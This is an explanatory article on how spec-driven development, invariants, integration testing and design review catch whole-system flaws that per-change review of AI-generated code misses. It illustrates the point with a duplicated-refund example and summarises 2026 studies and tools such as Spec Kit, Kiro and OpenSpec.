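# Engineering practices that catch whole-system flaws in AI-written software

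## What reviewing one change at a time can miss

AI coding assistants use large language models to write and alter software from instructions in ordinary language. The more independent ones, called coding agents, read a project's files, edit several of them, run the tests and return a finished change. A person then has to decide whether to keep it. A common method is per-step review, in which the person checks each AI-written change against its intended task before accepting it. This catches many faults but is much weaker against those that arise from how changes fit together. Software engineers have other practices for catching these faults, most of them older than AI coding assistants.

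*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces code review from the formal inspection meetings of the 1970s to the pull request, a proposed change that colleagues read and comment on before it joins the main code. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) describes a rule that at least one other engineer must review every change to the main repository (the shared store of a project's code). Google also encouraged small changes through its review tool, which labelled a change of 30 to 99 lines "medium-size" and gave changes of more than 300 lines increasingly disparaging labels.

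The same routine runs faster with an AI assistant. The person sets a short task, the agent makes the change, and the person accepts, corrects or discards it before setting the next. A mistake in a small change is easy to undo, there is never much new code to take in at once, and a person makes every decision to continue. Even Kamalı and colleagues, who want AI tools to take over much of the reviewing, keep people at the key decision points for the sake of judgement, accountability and the team's understanding of its own system.

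The reviewer sees only a small part of the program, though. Review tools show a diff, which is the lines that the change adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around them. They also show the task description and usually the results of some automatic tests. The reviewer can open the rest of the program in a few clicks, but little in the diff shows which parts of it matter.

### A refund paid four times

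Take a small online shop whose developer builds it with an agent, one reviewed change at a time.

Change 1 adds a job queue, a part of the program that runs slow tasks in the background. If a task times out (no answer comes back within the time allowed), the queue reruns it up to three times. The reviewer thinks of the shop's current tasks, such as resizing product photographs, and approves the change because resizing a photograph twice does no harm.

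Change 2 adds a refund function. It asks the payment provider (the outside company that moves the money) to pay the customer and, once the provider confirms, records the refund in the shop's database. Paying first is defensible, because recording first can leave a record of a refund that never went out. A staff member starts each refund by pressing a button, and if something goes wrong, they see an error on the screen and look into it. The reviewer approves this change too.

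Change 3 moves refunds onto the queue because staff are tired of waiting for the provider. The diff is a few lines long, and the program now hands the refund to the queue instead of calling the refund function directly. That is exactly what the task asked for, and the reviewer approves.

Suppose a customer returns a jacket that cost 40 pounds. The provider pays the 40 pounds, but its reply times out, and the refund function stops before recording anything. The queue registers a timeout and runs the task again, and the provider pays another 40 pounds, so a single lost reply is enough to double the refund. If the reply times out on all four attempts (the original and three retries), the customer receives 160 pounds and the shop's database shows no refund. Checking the database before each attempt would not help, because the earlier payments were never recorded.

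Every line in these changes is right for its own task. Retrying is right for photographs, and paying before recording is right when a person watches over each refund. But the shop has a whole-system flaw, a fault that no single change contains and that appears only when the parts work together. A reviewer who remembered both the retry rule and that refunds are paid before they are recorded could have stopped Change 3, but neither fact is in its diff, and the task gives no reason to look for them.

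### The main kinds of whole-system flaw

The jacket refund is a case of conflicting assumptions. The queue is safe only for tasks that can run twice without harm, the refund function is safe only if a person checks before running it again, and nobody wrote either condition down.

Other flaws break global rules, which apply across the whole program but are rarely mentioned in individual tasks. For example, the code of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, is organized in layers, and general-purpose helpers belong in the bottom one. *ContextCov* (2026), a paper on enforcing such rules automatically, gives the hypothetical example of an agent asked to add a function that tidies up file paths. The agent might well put it in a higher layer, beside the code that calls it. The function works, and the diff shows where it is, but a reviewer who compares the diff with the task finds nothing wrong because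 neither contains the rule.

Rules about data access can matter more than rules about folder structure. Software that serves many client companies from one installation needs tenant isolation, so that no client can see another's records. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on two systems whose developers relied heavily on generated code, found that developers had to systematically audit and enforce tenant isolation and access control by hand. The report attributes this to the generated code being written for minimal functionality, with little account of the wider system. This is a single report with no comparison group.

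Duplicated or tangled structure builds up more slowly. Picture three packages of code, A, B and C. One change makes A depend on B, a later one makes B depend on C, and some weeks afterwards another makes C depend on A. From then on nobody can safely alter one package without checking the other two, and the change that closed the loop may have added a single line. Researchers call patterns of this sort architectural smells. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) measures four of them in Java projects:

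- a circular chain of dependencies, as with A, B and C
- a package that depends on a less stable one
- a hub, which many components use and which itself uses many others
- a "god component", an oversized package with too many responsibilities

None of these stops a program from running. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small trial in which the model Sonnet 4.6 received a full list of features but no guidance on architecture. In three attempts, it produced complete, working systems with a flat structure in which everything shared one data store. They scored 3.00 out of 10 for adherence to the intended architecture, compared with 7.67 when the prompt described that architecture. Part of this gap is to be expected, since a model can hardly follow a design it hasn't been given. Still, the difference did not show in a demonstration, where every feature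 worked.

It is unclear whether agents degrade a program's structure faster than people do. SlopCodeBench is a benchmark that measures how agents degrade a codebase over many successive changes. However, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of Java projects in which Larsen and Moghaddam saw no change in how many architectural smells the code contained once teams started using agents.

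Even when every part works and the parts fit together, the system may not be what its owner needed. Suppose the shop's policy was to give refunds as store credit and nobody told the agent. Even a careful reviewer will not find the mistake by reading the code, because the policy is not in it.

Zietsman (2026) tested a miniature version of this with five short functions, each containing one planted bug that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. Four AI tools each reviewed every function five times without being told the convention. One function broke a medical coding rule about which codes can stand as a patient's principal diagnosis, and all 20 reviews missed it. Another swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude said in all five of its reviews that the swapped values were the official ones. Test scenarios that spelled out the conventions caught every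 bug, but they had an unfair advantage because they were written to target those bugs. The experiment was tiny and covered only single functions and AI reviewers. A human reviewer who sees only the code is in much the same position, except that people sometimes know the trade.

### How often human reviewers discuss architecture

Whole-system flaws are more of a worry because reviewers don't regularly look past the diff. The best evidence on this comes from code that people wrote. In *The Impact of Code Review on Architectural Changes*, Paixao, Krinke and colleagues (2021) collected 18,400 reviews from seven open-source systems and computed architectural metrics for the code in each. The metrics changed in 4,171 reviews, and the architectural change was significant in 731. The researchers read all 731 by hand and found that developers discussed the effect on the system's structure in only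 31% of them.

In more than two thirds of the reviews where the architecture changed substantially, the written record contains no discussion of the change. The researchers take this as a sign that developers were unaware of it. That may be too strong, since people also talk in meetings and chat channels that a review record does not capture. Still, the main problem seems to be that reviewers don't notice architectural changes. When they did give architectural feedback, the final change addressed it in 73% of cases, and the merged code tended to have a better structure than in reviews without such discussion.

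Review comments also seem to raise architecture erosion, the drift of a program away from its intended design, only rarely. In *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews*, Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022) checked by hand 21,274 review comments from 2014 to 2018 on Nova and Neutron, two large parts of the OpenStack cloud platform. They found that 502 comments, or 2.4%, raised a symptom of erosion, most often broken architectural rules, duplicated functions or circular dependencies. That percentage is probably higher than the share among review comments in general, because the researchers had selected most of the comments by searching for words such as "layer", "violation" and "duplicated". In a random sample of 1,063 comments without any of those words, seven raised a symptom.

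Li and colleagues also report that developers dealt with 89.6% of the symptoms that reviewers raised. That figure counts symptoms in abandoned changes as dealt with, though most of those changes had failed their automatic tests anyway. In merged changes, developers still fixed about 86% of the symptoms (312 of 361). Li and colleagues explain that reviewers seldom raise such symptoms because they concentrate on the submitted snippet and may not know the architecture well.

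Code review can improve structure even when nobody intends it to. *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (2019) covers more than 21,000 reviews in seven Java projects and examines 365 cases in which a code smell (a poor design choice in a file) became less severe during review. In 95% of those cases, the improvement was a side effect of a request about something else.

### Reviews of AI-written changes

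No study seems to have applied the design of Paixao and colleagues to agent-written pull requests yet. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) comes nearest, measuring how often a reviewer's comment names existing code that the pull request did not touch. One counted comment reads, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in another file. Of 92,042 comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 repositories, 6.5% named such code, though chance matches would account for roughly one percentage point of that.

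In a validation sample that three language models judged and people partly checked, about 82% of the measure's hits on agent pull requests were real references, but it found only 59% of the real references. A simple correction for both errors puts the true share near 9%. Even a real reference may only name a helper function, which falls far short of discussing architecture. Farrag found a similar pattern for human pull requests in the same repositories, with outside references more common in larger codebases and no robust difference between the two groups. The narrow view therefore seems to come from reviewing diffs, whoever wrote the code.

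In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) sorted 19,007 comments on agent pull requests into twelve themes. Functional correctness and feature logic accounted for 38.5% of the comments, the largest share, followed by restructuring and removal of redundant code at 14%. None of the themes is architecture, although the restructuring theme presumably includes some comments about duplication. A language model labeled the comments and matched a human annotator on 79% of a test set.

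*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. Of those that were reviewed, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI tools and 10.1% only by people. Overall, about one agent pull request in six had a human comment. The developer who ran the agent may still have read the change before opening the pull request, which leaves no trace on GitHub. In repositories with both human and agent pull requests, the human ones went without review slightly more often (34.5% against 28.9%). Among pull requests that did get a review, though, a far larger share of the human ones were reviewed only by people.

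*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* summarises an argument by Konrad and colleagues that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews. The numbers above are consistent with that but do not establish it. Farrag points out that the argument rests on a survey of tools and a case study with a single run.

### Five practices for the whole system

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that reading diffs was never the right way to protect a system's overall design, and that design documents, decision records and dedicated architecture reviews do it better. The paper also argues that agents should replace human inspection of changes, so its case benefits from understating what that inspection achieves. Still, studies of human reviewers mostly support its narrower claim about design.

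Specification-first (or spec-driven) development means writing and checking a statement of what the software must do before an agent generates any code. An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short, dated note of one design decision, its reasons and its consequences, which later developers and agents can consult. Stating invariants means writing down properties that must hold in every state the system can reach, for instance that the shop never refunds more than the customer paid.

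Testing the assembled system means running its real parts together, which most everyday tests do not do. A unit test runs one piece of code alone, often with a mock in place of a real component. A unit test of the refund function might use a mock payment provider that always replies at once, and the function would pass. An integration test runs two or more real components together, such as the queue and the refund function. An end-to-end test uses the assembled system as a user or an outside system would, for example by pressing the refund button in a running copy of the shop and checking how much money arrives.

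In a design review, a team examines the structure of the whole system, on a schedule or at a milestone rather than for any one change.

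## Writing the specification before the code

Conditions like the two that nobody wrote down in the refund example belong in the specification, where correcting a mistake only means editing a sentence.

### What counts as a specification

The word "specification" has no settled meaning. Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, had heard people use "spec" for any detailed prompt. After trying three tools labelled as spec-driven, she defined a specification in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* as a structured document (or set of documents) that describes in natural language how the software should behave and that guides a coding agent.

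Several other kinds of text sit close to a specification. For the shop's refunds, they might look like this:

- **Prompt:** "Move refunds into the background, because staff are tired of waiting."
- **Specification:** "The shop pays each approved refund at most once."
- **Plan:** "Refunds go through the existing job queue, and the orders database stores their status."
- **Task:** "Replace the direct call behind the refund button with a call to the queue."
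- **Test:** a short program that imitates a lost reply from the payment provider and counts the payments.

The prompt leaves most decisions to the model. The specification defines what the software must do, the plan defines how to build it, and the task list divides the plan into pieces that an agent can finish one at a time. People can read and dispute the specification before there is any code to test.

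The line between specification and plan is less clear in practice. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) contrasts the prompt "Add photo sharing to my app" with a short specification of the same feature. The prompt leaves the model to guess the formats, size limits and permissions. The specification allows JPEG and PNG files up to 10 MB and lets only the uploader delete a photo. It also names the storage service, which belongs in the plan by Piskala's own distinction. Böckeler was often confused about where to draw this line when she used one of the tools.

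A specification can also serve as a test. Piskala describes scenarios written in a fixed "given, when, then" form, such as "given an empty cart, when a customer adds an item, then the cart contains one item." People can read this as a requirement, and tools such as Cucumber can run it against the finished program. Context files are easier to distinguish from specifications. Böckeler explains that an agent reads a context file in every session, while a specification matters only for work on the functionality it covers.

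### How long the specification lasts

Böckeler distinguishes three variants by what happens to the specification after the agent has built the feature. In spec-first, someone writes a specification for the task at hand and may discard it afterwards. In spec-anchored, the team keeps the specification and edits it whenever the feature changes. In spec-as-source, people edit only the specification, and a tool generates the code from it. Every approach she found was at least spec-first, and many were vague about what should happen to the specification later.

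The choice matters a good deal for whole-system flaws because their parts can be added months apart. The shop added its retry rule in Change 1, but the rule caused damage when Change 3 was added. If the developer had written a specification for the queue and discarded it once the queue worked, whoever specified the refunds would have known no more than the reviewer who saw only the diff. An anchored specification would still contain the retry rule if somebody had kept it up to date.

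Spec-as-source goes furthest and is the least proven with language models. Böckeler tried an early version of a tool called Tessl, which turned each specification file into one code file with a do-not-edit comment at the top. She generated code several times from the same specification and got different results, so she kept making the specification more specific. Piskala points out that car makers already work this way with Simulink, a program for modelling control systems, and that nobody edits the C code it produces. But Simulink models have a strict format, which natural language lacks. Tessl's one-to-one arrangement also left no obvious place to put a rule that applies to many files.

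### Who writes and who approves in three tools

Spec Kit is GitHub's open-source toolkit for writing specifications before code with various coding agents. Kiro is a coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and OpenSpec is an open-source project from Fission-AI. In all three, a person decides what to build and judges the result, and the agent writes nearly all of the text.

| Tool | Document | Who writes it | Who approves it |
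|---|---|---|---|
| Spec Kit | Constitution (lasting principles for the project) | Agent, from the developer's principles | Developer |
| Spec Kit | Specification | Agent, from the developer's description and answers to questions | Developer |
| Spec Kit | Plan | Agent, from the developer's choice of technology | Developer |
| Spec Kit | Checklist on the quality of the requirements | Agent | Reviewer, who ticks each item |
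| Spec Kit | Task list | Agent | Developer, after an automatic consistency check |
| Kiro | Requirements | Agent, from the user's prompt | User, before the design starts |
| Kiro | Design | Agent | User, before the task list |
| Kiro | Task list | Agent | User, who then starts the work |
| OpenSpec | Proposal, specification changes, design and task list | Agent, in response to one command | Nobody has to, though the user can review them |
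| OpenSpec | Main specifications | Tool, by merging in the changes | User, by archiving the finished work |

GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* recommends the full sequence for production features. For small features, it recommends skipping the clarifying questions, the checklist and the consistency check. The consistency check compares the specification, plan and task list, and reports conflicts and gaps without changing anything. An earlier edition of the guide advises running it before implementation, while the plan and tasks can still change. If the checklist has unticked items, the implementation command prompts the developer for confirmation before going ahead. A final command compares the finished code with the documents and adds tasks for whatever is missing. According to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the developer is responsible for making sure the documents the agent generates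 are right.

Kiro's requirements follow a pattern called EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), in which most sentences take the form "WHEN something happens, THE SYSTEM SHALL respond in a certain way". According to Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the user should add missing scenarios and confirm the requirements before the agent starts on the design. Kiro also has a "Quick Spec" mode that produces all three documents without stopping for approval.

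Fission-AI's *OpenSpec* promotes the tool's lack of gates as an advantage over Spec Kit, which it calls "heavyweight". The documentation lists review as a step between proposing a change and applying it, but the user can edit any document at any time. Each change comes with a delta spec, which lists only the requirements that the change adds, modifies, removes or renames. When the user archives the finished change, the tool merges this list into the main specifications, which describe how the system currently behaves, according to OpenSpec's *Core Concepts*. That makes OpenSpec spec-anchored by design. Böckeler classed Kiro and Spec Kit as spec-first when she tried them in September 2025, and both have changed since.

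Approving a specification helps catch flaws only if the reviewer reads it carefully, and a tired reviewer can approve a bad specification as easily as a bad diff. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit gave her so many repetitive files for a medium-sized feature that she would rather have reviewed code.

### Finding contradictions before there is code

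GitHub observes that a company's rules on security, compliance and connections to other systems are often kept in someone's head, in a wiki nobody reads or in old chat messages. A specification puts these rules in one place, so a person or a program can compare them with one another. This is rarely possible when each step is reviewed separately.

Kiro has automated part of this comparison. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* describes a check that runs before the design and covers the whole set of requirements together. Among other things, it looks for requirements that make sense one by one but cannot all hold. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* works through an example with five rules for an order system, which in plain words are:

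1. If a customer submits an order and the goods are in stock, fulfil it.
2. If a customer submits an order and the goods are out of stock, put it on backorder.
3. Never put an order on backorder.
4. If a customer cancels an order, refund all its payments.
5. Never fulfil an order while it is cancelled and refunded.

A careful reader would notice that rules 2 and 3 conflict. The other conflict is harder to spot because it arises only when a customer cancels an order, gets a refund and then submits the same order again. If the goods are in stock, rule 1 requires the shop to send them and rule 5 forbids it. The check also finds that no rule covers an existing order that nobody has just submitted or cancelled.

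The check has three stages. First, a language model rewrites vague requirements into testable ones. Second, it translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and a solver groups the translations by meaning. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If nearly all the translations agree, Kiro uses the majority version. If two or so readings dominate, it asks the user to choose, for example whether "remove the record" means deleting it or hiding it and keeping it for audit. If the translations vary widely, Kiro discards them and the requirement needs rewording. Third, the solver searches for situations where two rules conflict or no rule applies, and Kiro shows the user each finding as a question with two possible answers.

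AWS added the check in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Kiro's account of it is a vendor's, with chosen examples and no figures for how many contradictions the check finds in real projects or how many of its alarms are false. Kiro does acknowledge that the solver can report problems in situations that could never arise, because people leave out facts that everyone in their trade takes for granted. One of its examples is that a refunded payment can't be refunded again.

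### The refund in three lines

That fact is exactly what the shop was missing. Suppose its developer had written these three lines before Change 3:

1. WHEN a background task times out, THE SYSTEM SHALL run it again, up to three times.
2. WHEN a staff member approves a refund, THE SYSTEM SHALL pay it through a background task and record it once the payment provider confirms.
3. THE SYSTEM SHALL pay each approved refund at most once, even if the provider's reply never arrives.

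Lines 1 and 2 are consistent with each other, and together they describe the shop that refunded 160 pounds for a 40-pound jacket. Line 3 exposes the flaw. If the provider pays but its reply is lost, line 1 makes the system run the task again, line 2 makes that task pay the customer, and line 3 forbids the second payment. A reader can notice this conflict without seeing any code. One repair is to amend line 2 so that every attempt at the same refund carries the same reference number. If the provider supports such numbers, it can recognize a repeated request and confirm the first payment without making another.

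A solver cannot find a conflict with a rule that is missing from the specification, so somebody still has to think of line 3. An agent drafting from "staff are tired of waiting" could easily write only the first two lines. Asking "What should happen if the provider does not reply?" would probably bring out the third, and Kiro's check is meant to raise questions about this kind of failure, among others.

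The shop's owner can also read the three lines. If the shop's policy is to give refunds as store credit, the owner can object to line 2, because refunds should not go through the payment provider.

A specification of behaviour does little to prevent tangled structure. The shop's code could satisfy all three lines and still contain a circular chain of dependencies or four copies of the same function. The plan can protect against this, but only if somebody thought to include rules about structure.

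The example is also easier than most real projects, because line 1 was already in the text. In a program that has grown for years, most rules exist only in the code. Kiro's check compares requirements with one another, and Spec Kit's consistency check compares three planning documents. If nobody had documented the retry rule, both checks could pass a refund specification that was internally consistent but wrong for the program. Finding the rule would require comparing the specification with the source code.

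### Removing one guarantee from a 717,725-line program

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, reports a case built around that comparison. The program was his own AI coding assistant, which runs inside VS Code and has 717,725 lines of code in 3,648 files. Much of it depended on one invariant, that the panel showing a request stays open until the request finishes. Closing the panel killed the request. A memory fault sometimes turned the panel grey. The user then had to either wait without seeing anything or close the panel and lose the work.

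Abenhaïm wanted a request to keep running after its panel was closed. When reopened, the panel had to show everything the model had produced in the meantime and then continue with the live output, without losing or repeating anything. This affected far more than the panel, because code throughout the program could assume that an open panel existed, including code that managed memory, restored saved content or ordered events. He judged that a change like this normally requires a rewrite because small steps would not achieve it.

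He used his own company's agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. After a first stage that moved the existing streaming code into a reusable library, the main change went through five phases, with a fresh session for each phase and for each repeated audit:

1. The agent studied the request and the code, and Abenhaïm confirmed the scope.
2. The agent wrote a specification that listed changes to 110 files. Abenhaïm skimmed it.
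3. The agent audited the specification against the source code and corrected the text. Abenhaïm repeated this until an audit found nothing, then froze the specification.
4. The agent wrote the code from the frozen text, and nobody inspected it.
5. The agent audited the code against the frozen text and corrected the code, until two audits in a row found nothing.

The third phase took 14 audits of about 35 minutes each. They produced about 85 corrections and increased the number of files in the specification from 110 to 160. The count was 122 after the second audit and didn't change in the next three, which might have looked like a good place to stop. The sixth audit brought it to 129, and the ninth added 16 files. The thirteenth added the last six, and the fourteenth found nothing.

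Abenhaïm attributes the growth to dependencies that earlier sessions had not noticed. Rereading the text probably exposed them because it gave the agent more specific things to search for. The first draft had to start from a request about panels and a stop button, so the agent looked for code connected with those. The draft then named particular data types, modules and operations, and a later session could search the source for everything that used them. For example, if the specification said that a closed panel no longer frees the memory of its request, a session checking that sentence would have to find whatever else relied on the memory being free, perhaps in a file that never mentions panels. Each correction then named more parts of the program, which other code also depended on.

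Working on text also let the agent treat the change as a whole. When Abenhaïm first asked for the code, the agent changed nothing and replied that a partial implementation would leave the program in an inconsistent state. It proposed ten steps, he asked for three, and the agent wrote the code in about two hours and 22 minutes. Another session of under an hour fixed the errors that the compiler and unit tests reported.

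The next 17 audits, of the code, led to 116 corrections. The number per audit again rose and fell, from 21 in the fourth to two in the fifth, then 13 in the eighth and ten in the fifteenth. The last two audits led to none. Abenhaïm then started the program for the first time, and it behaved as specified. The existing unit tests showed that nothing they covered had stopped working. He saw no bugs in about 30 further sessions of use.

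The operation took three days and cost 2,430 dollars in model charges, or roughly 12 dollars per correction. That figure leaves out Abenhaïm's own time and the work that went into the agent's standing instructions, which run to about 250,000 characters and contain hundreds of rules he added after earlier failures. Someone starting with an ordinary agent would not have these instructions.

### How much the case can support

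The file counts are the most useful result. The first draft listed 110 files, at most 58% of the 189 that the finished change touched. A developer who approved that draft after a quick look would have approved a plan that missed much of the change, with little in the text to show it. Even the frozen specification, after 14 audits, listed only 160 files. Both it and the finished change included 31 new files, so the 29 missing from the specification were probably existing files that the audits had not connected with the change. Some may have needed only minor edits, but Abenhaïm does not break them down.

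The correction counts are weaker evidence. The records of five of the 14 specification audits were lost in a technical migration, and Abenhaïm entered an estimate of five corrections for each, so 25 of the 85 specification corrections are guesses. The total of 201 corrections also mixes real defects with ambiguities and departures from the intended design. The same model wrote the specification and the code, found the faults in both and decided what counted as a fault. No independent reviewer checked how many of the 201 would have caused problems.

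Two clean audits also don't prove much when the one before them found ten problems. The number of problems found varied so widely between sessions that two clean audits in a row could be partly luck. The specification had to meet an even lower standard, since Abenhaïm froze it after a single clean audit. Later audits compared the code only with the frozen text, so a fault in that text could pass all of them.

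The claim of "no bug observed" rests mainly on Abenhaïm's own use of the program. The hard part of this change was handling a user closing or reopening a panel at any moment while output was arriving. Timing faults of this kind can be rare enough to miss. If one occurred in 1 of every 100 sessions, a user would still have about a 74% chance of seeing no fault in 30 sessions. The older unit tests could show that existing behaviour still worked, but none of them covered the new behaviour, and the agent wrote the tests that did.

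Abenhaïm is open about most of this. He designed the agent, and his company distributes it. He reports the result himself, and nobody else can see the program's source code. He has published the specification and more than 1,500 pages of session logs, mostly in French. Anyone can download the program and try closing a panel.

The largest gap is the lack of a comparison. Nobody gave the same agent the same task without a specification, or with one audit instead of 14, so the case cannot show which part of the procedure produced the results. Abenhaïm proposes that an independent operator repeat the procedure on a public codebase. That would address the reliance on a single, self-reported case with closed source code, but it would still need a second group working without the specification.

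## Whether specifications improve AI-written code

Unlike Abenhaïm's case, several studies from 2026 compare AI-written code with and without a specification, or with better and worse specifications. The researchers measured failed tests, quality scores and bug fixes. None counted whole-system flaws separately, so applying their results to those flaws requires a further inference.

### An experiment with three levels of detail

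The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026). Onagh and Nayebi asked 72 people to write a Python function with ChatGPT's help. All had taken requirements engineering courses within the previous five years. Half wrote a function that takes a day's calendar events and a meeting length and returns possible start times. The other half wrote one that decides whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests.

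Both task descriptions left gaps on purpose. The calendar task, for example, mentioned "typical working hours" without defining them. The researchers then divided the participants into three groups of 24:

- The no-specification group could prompt ChatGPT however they liked.
- The light-template group first had to write down the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions, plus acceptance criteria in the "given, when, then" form.
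- The detailed group first had to write down the goal, inputs, outputs, functions and constraints. They also had to list invariants, prohibited behaviour, edge cases (unusual inputs, such as an empty calendar) and rules for choosing between several valid answers.

Each participant wrote at least five tests and confirmed that the code passed them. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on it. The no-specification group failed an average of 21.54, the light-template group 19.67 and the detailed group 11.38. The light template cut failures by 8.7% and the detailed one by 47.2%. Only one of the 72 submissions passed every hidden test.

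The share of hidden tests that failed varied a lot by type:

| What the test checked | No specification | Light template | Detailed specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Constraints | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Edge cases | 48.2% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Tie-breaking | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

Results improved most on the invariant tests. For the resource task, an invariant might be that no unit of a resource goes to two requests at once. Without a specification, the code nearly always failed these tests, probably because the task description never mentioned such rules and ChatGPT had to guess them. Even the detailed group still failed about half of the constraint tests.

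The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A simple comparison of the three groups shows a clear difference (p < 0.001). A second analysis, which adjusted for the task, also estimated that the detailed group had about half as many failures, but the plausible range was 7% to 76% fewer. That result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205).

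The hidden tests also suited the detailed template. Onagh and Nayebi based them on the task descriptions and plausible domain rules, and sorted them into the five types above. Four of those types match or nearly match headings in the detailed template. Participants who used it still had to think of the rules themselves, but the headings showed them which kinds to consider. A team whose software mostly has other kinds of faults, such as speed or security problems, might gain less from the template.

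It is unclear which template headings helped. In Onagh and Nayebi's analysis, invariants, prohibitions and functional requirements were associated with more passed tests, and acceptance criteria with fewer. They suspect that acceptance criteria appeared more often in harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that only the light template had a heading for acceptance criteria, so the participants who wrote them were mostly in the weaker group, which used that template.

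### After a change in the requirements

Participants then received one new requirement, either that Friday meetings could not start after 3 p.m. or that at least one resource had to stay unallocated. Both changes were short but affected the whole function. The two groups with specifications had to update them before changing the code.

Onagh and Nayebi looked for regressions, which are tests that passed before the change and failed after it. Two submissions had regressions in the no-specification group, two in the light-template group and four in the detailed group. Affected submissions lost about one test each in the no-specification and detailed groups, and between four and five each in the light-template group. The paper describes the detailed group's regressions as shallower, which is true only in comparison with the light-template group. With only eight affected submissions in total,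 none of these differences means much.

The paper reports how far each group's predictions were from its results, and those figures imply that average pass rates after the change were about 40% for the no-specification group, 73% for the light-template group and 74% for the detailed group. Surprisingly, the light-template group had almost caught up with the detailed group, which Onagh and Nayebi do not discuss. Perhaps returning to even a short specification helped participants notice what was missing, or perhaps something else changed between the two phases. Either way, the contrast between 8.7% and 47.2% applies only to first drafts.

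The no-specification group overestimated its pass rate by about 23 percentage points, both before and after the change. The light-template group overestimated its rate by about 6 points before the change and underestimated it by 17 after. The detailed group underestimated its rate by 22 points before the change and 18 after.

The detailed group's predictions were about as inaccurate as the no-specification group's, but they were too pessimistic rather than too optimistic. That is the safer mistake, since someone who doubts the code is more likely to check it. Listing everything that could go wrong may have given participants more reasons for doubt.

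This experiment bears only indirectly on current agents and whole systems. Participants used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on tasks designed to take less than an hour. Current agents can search a codebase and run tests on their own, and may fill some gaps better. Each participant also produced a single function, which leaves little room for a whole-system flaw. Still, current agents working on whole systems probably also have to guess any rule that nobody states.

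### When an agent writes the specification for itself

Two other studies had agents write both the specification and the code, with no person reading the specification in between. They reached different results.

In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) gave an agent 32 feature requests for five open-source projects. The agent handled each request in four ways, two of which followed the stages of GitHub's Spec Kit. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability.

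| Workflow | What the agent does | Time | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Writes code from the request | 14.4 min | 3.46 |
| Direct with checks | Inspects the project first, writes the code, then checks it | 15.5 min | 3.50 |
| Full specification | Writes a specification, plan and task list, then the code | 24.0 min | 3.51 |
| Full specification with checks | Does the same, with an inspection before each stage and a check after it | 37.2 min | 3.66 |

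The inspections collect relevant files, existing interfaces and the project's conventions. The checks confirm, for example, that files named in the plan exist, and they run the project's tests once the code is finished. Taghavi and Bhavani added both to catch specifications that do not fit the program.

The full specification scored only 0.05 points higher than direct coding, and the paper reports no significance test for that difference. Quality rose in three projects and fell in two, including a drop from 3.75 to 3.35 in Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs. These results are not good evidence that writing a specification beat direct coding. It also took roughly ten minutes longer, but the times come from only 15 or 16 tasks per comparison, and the specification workflows had a higher time limit (90 minutes against 40).

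Adding checks to the full specification raised its score by 0.15 points, a statistically significant gain. However, human reviewers disagreed with the model that gave the scores. Comparing anonymous pairs of results from six tasks, they cast 19 votes for the version without checks, eight for the version with them and 33 for a tie. Six tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the votes are a reason to distrust differences of a tenth of a point. The projects' own tests did not help rank the workflows because at least 99.7% of them passed in every case.

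*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit on a different kind of task. It uses ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 command-line programs. The agent receives a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but whose code it cannot read, and it has to rebuild the program from scratch. Hidden tests then compare the new program's output with the original's.

Normally, one agent switches between exploring the original program and writing code. Chen and colleagues split this work between two agents that used the same model. The first only explored, trying extreme inputs, deliberate errors and combinations of options, and wrote a specification of how the program behaved. The second wrote the code from that specification and could still run the original to settle doubts.

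| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, specification first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% |

All four gains are statistically significant. With GPT-5.5, the share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests tripled, from 5.5% to 16.5%. The stronger model in each family gained more than the weaker one, which is evidence against the idea that better models will make specifications unnecessary. The larger gains may also mean that stronger models write better specifications.

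One of the programs, a text-template tool called gomplate, shows what can go wrong without a specification. Early on, the single GPT-5.5 agent read a complete list of gomplate's function groups. It never mentioned six of those groups again and left them out of the finished program, which failed 126 tests as a result. If the list had been in a specification, the agent could have checked its code against the list before stopping.

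Good specifications did not always produce good code. Chen and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 failed tests. In 52% of them, the specification described the behaviour correctly and completely, but the code did not follow it. In another 40%, the specification omitted the behaviour, described it wrongly or was too vague. The test environment caused the remaining 8%.

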